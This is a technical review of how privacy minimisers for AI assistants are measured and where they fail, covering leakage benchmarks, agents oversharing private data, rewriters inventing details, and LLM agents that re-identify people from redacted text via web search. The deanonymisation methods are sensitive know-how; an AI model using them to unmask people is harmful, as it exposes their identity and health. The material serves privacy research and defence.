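PAPILLON, the system in which a local model rewrites prompts for a remote one, sent the remote model 7.5% of the private details in its developers' test. When Huang and colleagues tested it on medical questions, 46.7% to 62.7% of its prompts leaked some private information. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including whether they count leaked details or prompts that contain a leak.

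| | Siyan and colleagues: 7.5% | Huang and colleagues: 46.7% to 62.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Share of each query's private details in the prompt, averaged over queries | Share of prompts with at least one leaked detail |
| Details that count | Everything a model redacted, mostly names and employers, whether or not the task needed it | Only sensitive details that the task did not need |
| Requests | 237 real chats about applications, finances and quoted emails | Medical exam questions with invented private details added |
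| Local model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (46.7%), Qwen-2.5-7B (55.0%), Qwen-2.5-1.5B (62.7%) |
| Instructions | Optimised for this local model on similar chats | PAPILLON's original instructions, the same for every local model |
| Leak detection | A model judge | Matching words or similar meaning |

The remote models differed too, but this cannot have affected leakage, because the local model writes the prompt before the remote one is involved.

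Much of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. Huang and colleagues also measured the share of private details leaked, which for PAPILLON was 16.7% with Llama-3.1-8B, 23.9% with Qwen-2.5-7B and 40.8% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The closest comparison for the original 7.5% is therefore 16.7%. The original figure can also be roughly converted to a rate by prompt. The original queries contain about three private details each. If every query had exactly three, between 7.5% and 22.5% of prompts would have leaked something, depending on how the leaks were spread across prompts.

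The type of request also matters. With Qwen-2.5-7B, PAPILLON leaked something in 55.0% of medical requests but only 6.9% of general ones, counted in the same way. The instructions may explain part of the remaining difference. On its developers' own data, PAPILLON leaked 17.4% of details before its instructions were optimised, close to the 16.7% in the medical test.

Comparing the two units also shows how many details a leaking prompt reveals. The medical requests average 3.34 unnecessary private details each, so a leaking prompt revealed about 1.2 of them with Llama-3.1-8B and about 2.2 with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Qwen, the smallest model, leaked on only a third more requests than Llama but revealed more than twice as many details.

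Changing the judge can change measured leakage even when the requests stay the same. In August 2026, Siyan and colleagues reran the unoptimised system on the same 237 queries, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Measured leakage rose from 17.4% to 24.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.8% to 29.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 27.8% to 44.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Rewrites vary between runs, but leakage rose for all three models, which suggests that the newer judge is stricter.

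### How well model judges agree with people

Siyan and colleagues checked both of PAPILLON's judges against human judgments. For leakage, five people looked at 50 rewritten prompts, each with its list of private details and the judge's count of leaks, and said whether they agreed with the count. The majority agreed for 43 prompts (86%). In five of the other seven, the judge had reported a leak in a clean prompt, which is the safer mistake. Agreement might have been lower if the participants had counted the leaks themselves before seeing the judge's count.

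The quality judge, which compares each local answer with the original one, did worse. People agreed with it on 17 of the 26 pairs where it passed the local answer (65.4%) and on 17 of the 24 where it did not (70.8%). Random guessing would have agreed with people about half the time. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and the local answer passes if the two verdicts contradict each other, so contradictory verdicts raise the quality score. PAPILLON's four-point lead over the local model alone is small compared with the judge's error rate of about a third.

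A language-model judge is more accurate when given a narrower question. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of the protected details in each task and the people who should not receive them. To report a leak, the model had to quote the leaked text and identify where it went and at which step. It agreed with a human reviewer on 92% of 50 tasks and 95.5% of 157 details. All 50 tasks came from one agent, so the judge may be less accurate on other agents.

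Such a judge can still miss whatever is not on its list. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check rewritten prompts for any privacy problem, it flagged 76.4% of the prompts PAPILLON had rewritten. In 50.8% of the prompts, it found clues that could identify someone in combination, which a test for individual details would miss.

### Cost scores and percentage reductions

Li and Xu checked the cost score that ToolMinimize gives each tool call by having three models rate 73 simulated calls from 1 to 5 for sensitivity, harm and the risk of identifying someone. The models' ratings were fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

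The models' sensitivity ratings had a correlation of −0.26 with the cost score, so calls rated as more sensitive tended to have slightly lower cost scores. This was mostly because 18 emails and other messages had a cost score of zero, however private their contents. When GPT-4o judged each detail separately instead, the correlation was 0.04, with a plausible range from −0.20 to 0.28.

Li and Xu point out that the models rated most calls near the top of the scale, with a median of 4.3, which left little variation for any score to match. This may explain the weak correlation, but it doesn't show that the score measures harm. They rely instead on how the score ranks methods. They changed the weights for sensitivity and trust in 110 ways, and ToolMinimize always scored lowest among the methods that kept calls valid. But every version used the same detector and the same rule for what a tool needs,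 so this check couldn't reveal a mistake in either. The score is more useful for comparing methods on the same calls than for deciding whether a particular call is safe.

The paper reports a 73.6% reduction for simulated calls, well below the 95% fall in their average cost. It does not define the 73.6% figure, but its other results strongly suggest that this is the average of the percentage reductions in each scenario. Li and Xu state that they count messages with a cost of zero as a 0% reduction. At least 22 of their 90 scenarios started at zero, so even a perfect minimiser could average no more than 75.6%. The paper reports 71.1% for the 90 scenarios, just below that limit.

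An example with three scenarios shows how far apart the two calculations can be.

| Scenario | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Calendar | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Email | 0 | 0 | Counted as 0% |
| Average of the three reductions | | | 65% |
| Reduction in the total | 24 | 1 | 96% |

The paper's percentages for live calls are reductions in average cost, but one table lists them in the same column as the simulated result. Testers should state how they calculated each percentage and report scenarios with no initial cost separately.

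### Valid calls and completed tasks

A valid call may not do what the user wanted, as with ToolMinimize's failed map requests. A calendar event called "Appointment" in "New York" is also valid, but it no longer shows which building the user should go to.

In the booking example, all 100 of minimiser A's calls could be valid even though only 90 produced the right booking. The developer would find the other ten by checking the restaurant, date, time and party size in the platform's records. Comparing each result with the unminimised call's result, as Li and Xu did, isolates the effect of rewriting. But this comparison would count a booking as a success if both calls reserved the wrong table.

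### PrivacyLens and AgentDAM

PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark by Shao and colleagues, tests whether a model leaks private facts when it acts for a user. It expands short descriptions of privacy-sensitive situations into stories and records of an agent's earlier steps, then asks the model for the final action, such as an email. The leakage rate is the share of responses that contain any of the sensitive facts. A model that refuses to help leaks nothing, so there is also an adjusted rate, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes as the leakage rate among helpful responses. Staab and colleagues note that PrivacyLens gives the model all the context in advance and tests a single action, so it does not measure what an agent would look up or disclose along the way.

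*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-like forum and GitLab, a platform for software projects. Each task comes with a synthetic chat, email or document that contains the information the agent needs and some private facts it doesn't need. In one task, the agent must comment on a colleague's code, but the chat also mentions someone's upcoming absence. A task counts as leaking if GPT-4o finds any of the unnecessary facts in the text of any action. Software checks the final state of the site to determine whether the task succeeded.

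The models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers ran them with ordinary instructions and with a privacy prompt that included worked examples. They also asked five of the models directly whether sharing the private facts would be acceptable.

| Model | Would share, when asked | Leaked | Leaked with the privacy prompt | Tasks completed, before and after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5%, 41.5% |
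| GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1%, 32.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 23.2% | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0%, 42.3% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 25.2% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3%, 29.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2%, 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not asked | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0%, 30.9% |

Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that asking a model about privacy makes it look more careful than it is. However, the table they base this on lists task-completion figures in its privacy-score column. With the privacy scores from their main results, given above, the conclusion clearly holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The two Llama models leaked less than their answers suggested. Every agent also failed more than half of its tasks, which can lower measured leakage because an agent that never reaches the comment box can't leak anything there.

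The mix of tasks strongly affects the average. Without the privacy prompt, at least one model leaked in 162 of the 246 tasks, including 89 of the 96 forum-post tasks. With the prompt, the total fell to 73 and the forum-post count fell to 18, so forum posts account for most of the improvement. The count for GitLab comments rose from 10 to 11 out of 20.

### Agent benchmarks from 2026

Newer agents complete most of their tasks, so failures no longer lower measured leakage as much, but refusals still can. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.7%, but GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of scenarios and Claude only 1.7%. Among the scenarios they attempted, the leak rates were 32.4% and 14.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% of those it attempted.

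*MPCI-Bench* (2026) adds images, and its results support the claim that models recognise privacy norms better than they follow them. Qwen3-VL-30B did well when asked about the norms but leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should not have shared them. GPT-5 leaked text in 20.2% of such cases and images in 56.9%, so a test that checked only text would have missed most of these leaks. Agents usually leaked an image by attaching the file.

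AgentCIScope, published in October 2026, has the most extensive recent results. Guo and colleagues ran 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and a calendar. Each task has about three protected details and counts as leaking if any of them reaches someone who should not have it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to update a hiring manager on job applicants and included one applicant's criminal record from a background check. This table covers six of the 12 agents, each a model combined with the software that runs it.

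| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

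These rates are far higher than an ordinary user should expect. The researchers worded the tasks to make oversharing more likely, for example by asking for an update in the source's own words, and then kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had leaked. The results are better suited to comparing agents. They also show that measured leakage depends on the surrounding software and the number of runs, so a minimiser tested once per request could pass by luck.

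The agents were least likely to leak details that are easy to recognise as sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. An agent would therefore look safer on a test set made up mostly of identifiers than on one drawn from ordinary emails.

PrivacyBench, the benchmark of task sequences that Staab and colleagues used for PrivacyFlow, lists who may know each sensitive fact and defines a leak as disclosure to anyone else. In a pilot with an OpenClaw agent, the researchers found 87 privacy failures in 240 tasks. The agent had completed the task in 67 of those failures, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have missed them.

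Few of these benchmarks compare recent models with and without a minimiser, though some measure the effect of a privacy prompt. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) scores 200 responses for leaks and omissions, and counts a response as clean if it has neither. With a privacy prompt, GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.5% of responses and was clean in 70.7%. The remaining 14.8% leaked nothing but left out something the task needed. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest omission rate without the prompt, at 10.8%, but its rate was higher with the prompt.

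Fu and Fu tested ArguShield, their filter for tool calls, on 123 AgentDAM tasks but did not name the model that ran them. The filter reduced the share of protected values that the agent sent without permission from 74.6% to 12.8%, and the share of tasks with at least one such leak from 79.7% to 20.3%. The agent completed 96.7% of the tasks without the filter and 93.5% with it.

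## Recovering private facts from minimised text

A recipient can infer facts that were not sent by combining the remaining details with general knowledge or web searches. A minimiser with a low leakage rate may therefore still reveal the user's identity or illness.

### How three ordinary details identify someone

Suppose a remote model receives this prompt from someone in Eastmere, an invented town of 100,000 people:

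> I'm a nurse in Eastmere with twins at home, and I work nights. How do I keep my insulin cold during a twelve-hour shift?

The prompt contains no name, number or diagnosis, but almost everyone who uses insulin has diabetes, so the question reveals her condition. The other details narrow down who she is, as the invented figures in this table show.

| Detail | Share who match | People who still fit |
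|---|---|---|
| Lives in Eastmere | | 100,000 |
| Is a nurse | 1% of residents | 1,000 |
| Has twins | 2% of those nurses | 20 |
| Works nights | 20% of those with twins | 4 |

About four people would fit all the details (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4). None of these details would worry most people, but a colleague who saw the prompt could probably name the writer. A minimiser could remove the mentions of the twins and the town without changing the answer. Removing only the mention of the twins would leave about 200 people who fit.

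Each share must apply to the people who still fit, not to the whole town. If 5% of all residents work nights, using that figure in the last row would give one person instead of four. Siyan and colleagues, who also estimate group size by multiplying shares, warn that treating related details as independent often makes a group look too small. Underestimating the group at least leads to more caution.

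Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of people in the United States. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) recounts her result and adds that such attacks long required either data in tables or hours of work by a skilled investigator, which protected most people who wrote under a pseudonym.

### Attacks by inference and the adversarial anonymiser

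Language models removed much of that protection because they can read ordinary prose. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues showed that a model can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues scattered through several comments, even if the writer never states them.

Staab and colleagues later used the same attack as a defence, a method they call adversarial anonymisation. An attacking model reads the text and guesses personal attributes, then a rewriting model changes the passages that led to those guesses. These steps repeat until the attacker can no longer infer anything or the program reaches a set number of rounds. This is more demanding than removing names, because the rewriter has to change any wording that helps the attacker.

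The attacker looks for eight attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. In the nurse's prompt, it would find the job and the town. The list does not cover the twins or the insulin, so the loop could stop with both still in the text. The loop also stops when one attacker fails, and a recipient may use a better one.

### Attackers that search the web

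Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how a model with web search matched scientists' accounts of their projects in these interviews to published papers, and so to the papers' authors. According to Lermen and colleagues, this attack identified six of the 24 scientists it was tried on.

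Their own agent found nine of 33. They also tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, account handles and personal links, and asked the agent who the person was. It identified 226 of them correctly and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile. People who openly link to their real names are easier to find than those who hide them, so the success rate would probably be lower for typical pseudonymous users. The low price matters more, because it makes the attack practical to try on many people.

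Nobody outside Anthropic could be sure who the interviewed scientists were, so those matches depended on human judgement. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by using 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. Reviewers redacted direct identifiers, and the researchers blocked search results from the original Reddit forum. They tested 15 model configurations, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

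Web search improved the results of all four models that were tested both with and without it. Without search, three of the four still identified 15% to 28% of people from what they had learned in training, so a recipient doesn't need a search tool to recognise someone with a public profile. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the models rated as high confidence. An attacker could use these ratings to discard most wrong guesses without checking them by hand.

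These tests focus on people who have left traces online. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). A single prompt is usually shorter than an interview and gives an attacker less information, but a provider may have years of prompts from the same account.

The results also cast doubt on a model's estimates, made from memory, of how many people a description fits. In Grötzner and Tippe's 27 hardest prompts, all the failures to protect personal data came from long requests for career advice. The rewriting model left a particular published paper and a niche subject in one user's request because the advice would have made little sense without them. A search agent could start from such clues, and the rewriting model had no search tool to find out how few people they fitted.

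### Which defences survive a search

Masking names and places does little against such agents. Wen and Li masked the named entities in a sample of transcripts that an attacker had already identified correctly. For 85.3% of these transcripts, at least one attacker still succeeded. Any single attacker would succeed less often than the whole set, but a user cannot choose which one she faces.

Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the attackers' average accuracy. Some attackers noticed that the false details did not fit the real person and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details would also spoil many requests to an assistant, as with the realistic substitutes in Priya's email.

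A privacy instruction in the attacking model's system prompt reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found that name during its search. Such an instruction may stop an honest provider's model from revealing who someone is, but it offers no protection from a recipient who writes the instructions.

A stronger defence is to have a search agent look for identifying details before the text is rewritten. AURA, the system presented in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), does this once, at the start. The agent extends Staab's eight attributes with whatever else could identify this particular person. AURA then runs the loop of guessing and rewriting, without web search, to find the risky passages. It masks them, writes several possible replacements and chooses the version that reveals least.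 If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least useful content.

The researchers tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews, all of which an earlier search attack had identified. The attacking models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, and the ranges below cover all three.

| Protection | Interviews re-identified, of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 |
| Staab's adversarial anonymiser | 10 to 12 |
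| AURA, with its versions that add details for each person | 0 to 7 |

The 2026 attackers defeated the older anonymiser in about a fifth of these difficult cases, although its developers had not designed it to withstand web search. AURA kept 72% to 76% of the linked facts about people and their views that a researcher might want to study.

An assistant could not use AURA unchanged as a minimiser. AURA first gives the original text to a model that searches the web, so the search provider could learn the details AURA is meant to hide. The rewriting can run locally, since Li and colleagues obtained similar protection with open models of 27 and 35 billion parameters. A private version would also need a local way to identify rare details, such as downloaded population statistics, which would cover jobs and towns but not published papers.

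### Guessing what a placeholder hides

An attacker may want a missing detail instead of a name. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could recover such details from the prompts that their search had minimised. They gave Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini Flash 1.5 the minimised text and asked for the original wording behind each placeholder or vaguer phrase. The models could guess once per detail or answer "Unknown".

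| Source of the prompts | Redacted details recovered | Generalised details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| CaseHOLD | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| ShareGPT | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| WildChat | 7.7% | 11.9% |

Redaction did better in all four sets. In a related test on WildChat, the attackers tried to guess each type of detail that the search had hidden. Their first guess at a name was right 90.3% of the time with the original text and never with the minimised text. For occupations, the rate fell from 85.4% to 8.0% rather than to zero, probably because the task often suggests the writer's job.

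Even a low recovery rate per detail can affect many prompts. If a ShareGPT prompt has six redacted details and an attacker recovers each with a probability of 5.1%, the chance of recovering at least one is 1 − 0.949⁶, or 27%. This assumes that the guesses are independent, but successes probably cluster in prompts with many clues, so fewer prompts would be affected.

Stronger attackers could do better than the two models tested. Both models date from 2024 and were told to rely only on the text they were given. They could not search for a company that matched a described product, or compare a prompt with earlier ones from the same account. They also had to recover the original wording, but an attacker often needs less. Someone who concludes that HOSPITAL_1 treats cancer has learned Priya's secret without knowing which hospital it is. The results therefore show that the placeholders hid exact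 details well from two older models, but not how much a current agent could infer.

### Undoing random noise

Adding noise to a text mathematically limits what each altered word reveals, but the surrounding words can help an attacker undo the changes. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who knows the noise method and its privacy setting. The attacker adds noise to three similar texts in the same way and shows a language model each original alongside its noisy version. The model then tries to restore the target's text.

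One of their tests used Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops by ten authors. A method called SanText had already replaced the more sensitive words with random words of related meaning. This table shows the results for the strictest privacy setting. Similarity has a maximum of 1, for texts with the same meaning, and the last two columns give the share of reviews whose author a trained classifier identified correctly.

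| Version of the review | Similarity to the original | Author named, classifier trained on originals | Author named, classifier trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 95.0% | |
| After SanText | 0.42 | 43.2% | 82.9% |
| Restored by GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 32.8% | 68.6% |
| Restored by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 57.6% | 79.2% |

Both models recovered part of the lost meaning. GPT-4o-mini also made the writers harder to recognise, probably because it replaced some of their style with its own, while Gemini made them easier for the classifier trained on the original texts to recognise. The researchers suggest that users could add noise to their text and then run such a model themselves, which makes the text more readable and sometimes more private.

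A classifier trained on altered reviews identified the author in 82.9% of cases without any restoration, which is more worrying than either restoration result. A user who relies on noise should therefore assume that the attacker knows which method she uses.

### Direct, paraphrased, inferred and combined leaks

These attacks exploit different weaknesses, so it helps to know which ones a minimiser leaves. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort the leaks it found in rewritten prompts into four types. The invented examples below involve a user who wants to hide her recent divorce or, in the last row, her identity. The percentages are shares of rewritten prompts.

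| Type of leak | Example in the rewritten prompt | Presidio | PAPILLON | Ngong and colleagues' method | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "I got divorced in May" | 51.8% | 15.8% | 21.0% | 23.0% |
| Paraphrased | "My marriage ended this spring" | 2.6% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Inferred | "My ex has the children at weekends now" | 10.6% | 12.8% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Combined | "A night nurse in Eastmere with twins" | 34.6% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 39.6% |

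Presidio mostly failed by leaving private details in place. The three methods that use a language model to rewrite prompts left fewer such details, and their most common problem was leaving clues that reveal private facts when combined. PAPILLON had the fewest direct leaks but the most leaks through combined clues. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its heavy paraphrasing, which changes the words but keeps related facts together.

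The trained rewriter's reward helps explain its 39.6%. The reward penalised each private detail separately, so clues that were harmless alone but revealing together brought no penalty. The researchers acknowledge that it does little against inference, or against an attacker who links several prompts. Adding a group-size estimate to the reward might help, although Siyan and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to optimise one.

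GPT-4o-mini had the original prompt for comparison and judged whether the remaining clues could identify the user. It did not try to identify anyone, so the percentages describe suspected risk. Wen and Li verified an identity in only 3.4% of Anthropic's interviews. The texts are too different for a direct comparison, but many of the combinations of clues that GPT-4o-mini flagged would probably not lead a real attacker to a name.

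### How clues build up over several requests

Suppose the nurse mentions her town on Monday and splits the other details across three conversations. The figures are the same as before, with 5% of all residents working nights.

| Message | New detail | Residents who fit this detail | Residents who fit everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, about washing uniforms | Nurse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wednesday, about school places | Twins | 2,000 | 20 |
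| Friday, about sleeping in daylight | Works nights | 5,000 | 4 |

A minimiser that required at least five people to match would approve all three messages if it judged them separately. Personal details built up similarly within single conversations in Wen and Li's interviews. Of the personal attributes that came out, 47.7% did so in the opening answer and the other 52.3% over the next seven rounds.

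The recipient has to know that the messages come from the same user. This is trivial if the user has an account, and companies that share data can also link two tool calls that contain the same phone number or exact address. Li and Xu counted such shared details in 13 tasks that needed several calls, and ToolMinimize reduced them from 17 to five. That makes calls harder to link, but the count leaves out details that appear only once, such as the nurse's job in one call and her twins in another.

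A recipient can also infer facts that don't appear in a list of what the assistant has sent. For example, AirGapAgent's conversational model could sometimes guess a user's name or gender from her email address. For a single booking, the assistant could give a temporary forwarding address with no name in it.

The content of messages may link them even when they share no account or repeated detail. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves and had language models match the halves. They also linked accounts across websites and across film forums. In the most successful setting, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. Linking people by their film discussions was much harder, and they found only 2.8% of the true matches when they required 99% of proposed matches to be correct. Switching accounts may therefore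 protect someone who reveals little each time, but it is unreliable for someone who keeps describing her life.

### Session budgets

A session budget would limit what a recipient can learn from a user's combined requests. Before each message, the minimiser would add the new details to a record of earlier ones and check the total against a limit. For the nurse, the limit could be that her combined details must fit at least five people. On Friday, the minimiser would generalise "night shifts" to "irregular hours", answer with the local model or ask her. Li and Xu mention session-level budgets as future work for ToolMinimize, whose cost score currently treats each call separately.

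The record of disclosures would have to include the original detail behind each vaguer version, as well as the words sent, because recipients can combine messages. For example, "a town in the north-east" in one message and "a town with a large hospital" in another may together identify Eastmere. The record would also have to include which recipients belong to the same company or exchange data, and what they could infer from facts they already hold. The disclosure budget cannot reset when a conversation ends, because the recipient may keep its copy. The record is itself sensitive and must stay on the trusted side.

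Total privacy loss is hard to calculate. A simple sum of sensitivity scores would count the same phone number each time the assistant sent it, although the recipient learns nothing new from the second copy. It would also miss the drop from 1,000 matching people to 20 when the detail about twins is combined with the nurse's job. A group-size estimate handles both cases, but only for details with known population figures.

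A budget for random noise can be calculated exactly because the privacy losses from separate words add up. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested this within single documents, giving every Yelp review a total budget of about 208, which allows ε = 1 for each word in a review of average length. A review twice as long gets only 0.5 per word and therefore more noise, while a short one may hardly change. For SanText, this often preserved more meaning than a constant setting per word, but in many cases it also made authors easier to identify. An assistant also does not know how many requests a user will make, so it could use up the whole budget on early requests and have nothing left for an important later one.

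PrivacyFlow, the planning stage for agents described earlier, comes closer to a working session budget because it estimates what a recipient already knows before each task. But it keeps no running total, so it cannot guarantee a limit. Its test counted disclosures of listed facts, whereas a test of a session budget would have to give an attacker web search and the whole series of messages, and measure how much more the attacker could infer after each message.

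## When the minimiser makes mistakes or is manipulated

Inference attacks can succeed even when a minimiser has handled the text correctly. A minimiser can also make mistakes, which are hard to notice because the user usually sees only the assistant's final answer. These mistakes have different causes that need different remedies, and researchers have tested only some of those remedies.

### Vague tasks

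If Elena tells her assistant to "sort out Friday evening" instead of asking for a table for four, the minimiser has to guess which of her records the task needs. Bagdasarian and colleagues measured how vague task descriptions affect AirGapAgent, which selects records before the conversation with the third party begins. They replaced each full task description with its general domain, such as health or recommendations. The third party asked plain questions and did not try to manipulate the agent.

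| Task | Domain | Privacy score, full description and domain only | Private fields the minimiser left out, full description and domain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's appointment | Health | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Flu vaccine | Health | 99.7%, 56.7% | 94.4%, 56.7% |
| Social worker's visit | Health | 98.5%, 56.5% | 76.5%, 53.5% |
| Restaurant booking | Scheduling | 99.8%, 96.6% | 91.4%, 81.8% |
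| Job interview | Scheduling | 95.2%, 95.5% | 86.0%, 79.5% |
| Film ideas | Recommendations | 95.7%, 50.0% | 94.3%, 34.8% |
| Restaurant ideas | Recommendations | 93.1%, 53.8% | 89.0%, 37.4% |
| Holiday ideas | Recommendations | 95.0%, 53.2% | 88.5%, 35.2% |
| Average | | 96.8%, 68.6% | 89.6%, 56.9% |

Film ideas scored lowest when the minimiser was given only the domain. A film recommender doesn't need the user's diet or holiday preferences, and with the full description the minimiser left out nearly all such fields. But the recommendations domain also covers restaurants and holidays, where some of those fields are useful, so the minimiser could not rule them out from the domain alone. The conversational model was given the same vague description and protected only about a quarter of what the minimiser had wrongly let through.

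The other two recommendation tasks probably don't explain the whole fall. The researchers' labels for the film task differ from those for the restaurant task on six of the 26 fields and from those for the holiday task on five, yet the minimiser let through almost two-thirds of the private fields. It seems to have let through most of what anyone might use to make any kind of recommendation.

The remaining rows fit this explanation. Booking a table and arranging an interview need nearly the same data, so the domain described either task almost as well as the full text did. A doctor may properly ask for most health information, so reading "health" broadly did no harm there, but a pharmacist arranging a flu vaccine needs much less.

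The obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask what the task is before it selects any records, but the paper does not test this. The researchers tried different standing privacy instructions. One that allowed only minimal sharing resisted attacks well but made the agent less useful in ordinary conversations. A short question would probably inconvenience Elena less than that loss of usefulness.

### Rewrites that change the request

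A model that rewrites a whole prompt can protect the user's data but lose the purpose of her request. In one example from Siyan and colleagues' PAPILLON, the user wanted better wording for an email to a colleague, Sandy, that suggested collecting a monitor and a laptop by Uber because that was cheapest and quickest. The local model instead sent the remote model a question about how best to ship delicate electronics, and received a guide to carriers, packaging and insurance. It then added this advice to the email, which now told Sandy to use FedEx or UPS, with the caveat that this might cost more than an Uber.

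In another example, the user pasted a message saying that a contact had accepted 1.75 instead of 2.00. The local model sent the remote model a request for a description of a negotiation that ends in a compromise, and the remote model generated a fictional one between two companies. The final email referred to this fictional negotiation as something the other person had shared.

Both prompts scored zero for leakage, so they would pass a test of privacy alone. Siyan and colleagues also measured how similar each final answer was to the remote model's answer, and noticed that low similarity tended to go with prompts that had strayed from the request. These two examples scored 0.71 and 0.76, close to the average of 0.73, so that measure would not have flagged them. A more direct check would be to compare the rewritten prompt with the original request before sending anything.

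Rewriters also add sensitive details that the user never gave. Huang and colleagues found such additions in 7.2% of the rewrites they examined, including 9.2% of PAPILLON's and 6.6% of those from their own trained rewriter. One medical question described a child who suddenly turned pale and stopped running. The rewriter kept the clinical facts but added that the child was playing with a pet Chihuahua. That detail probably does no harm, but an invented allergy or medicine could change the remote model's answer.

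The reward used to train this rewriter does little to discourage it from inventing details. It penalises the private details listed for each request, and that list doesn't include details the rewriter makes up. The length penalty applies only above a target, so an invented detail doesn't lower the reward if the prompt is short.

Huang and colleagues leave explicit constraints against invented details to future work, and Siyan and colleagues suspect that prompting alone may not be enough. Software could search the rewrite for names, numbers and other specific terms that are not in the original. This would catch invented details such as the Chihuahua, but it would also flag legitimate generalisations, such as "the Paris area" in place of a street address, so the program would need a record of the intended replacements.

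### False alarms and missed details

Li and Xu tested ToolMinimize, their rewriter for tool calls, on 20 harmless requests. It detected private data in four of them (20%) and rewrote two (10%). With so few requests, the true rate of needless rewriting could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. To the user, this error looks as if the assistant ignored part of her request.

Misses are more common. ToolMinimize finds only 43.5% of direct identifiers, or 73.9% with named-entity recognition, so even the better version sends about one in four unchanged. Its patterns are designed for US formats, so they may find fewer identifiers in data from other countries.

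Most everyday calls may contain nothing private, so even a low false-alarm rate can affect many of them. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 calls, and 100 of them each contain one identifier that the tool does not need. At the measured rates, the basic version would stop about 44 of these identifiers, miss about 56 and needlessly rewrite about 90 of the 900 harmless calls.

Li and Xu also estimated that the misses could add as much as 4.09 per scenario to their cost score if every missed detail were unnecessary. That is about seven times the 0.59 they report after rewriting, which is based on the details the program found. The estimate excludes kinds of data that the program does not look for. Their evasion test showed that someone who disguises private data can still get some of it past the detector.

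Other detectors have similar limits. *RedactionBench* (2026) scores redaction on 200 hand-labelled documents. OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and the most capable general models, equipped with tools, averaged 0.71. On a subset of 48 documents, the same class of models scored 0.81 and people scored 0.77, so a user who checks the minimiser's work will miss things too. Small language models trained for redaction did worse than even smaller specialised detectors, so a developer running detection on a phone may get better results from a specialised detector.

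To reduce false alarms, Li and Xu suggest confidence thresholds, a confirmation step for the user, or a language model that checks whether each flagged detail is unnecessary. Stricter thresholds would usually cause more misses, so a developer should measure both kinds of error again after changing the thresholds.

### Hostile content

AirGapAgent's minimiser reads only the user's task and records, and its developers assume both are trustworthy. But real records include emails and shared documents that other people wrote. Some minimisers also read web pages, forms or tool results to judge what a recipient needs. Language models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data, so a model can treat a sentence in an email as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

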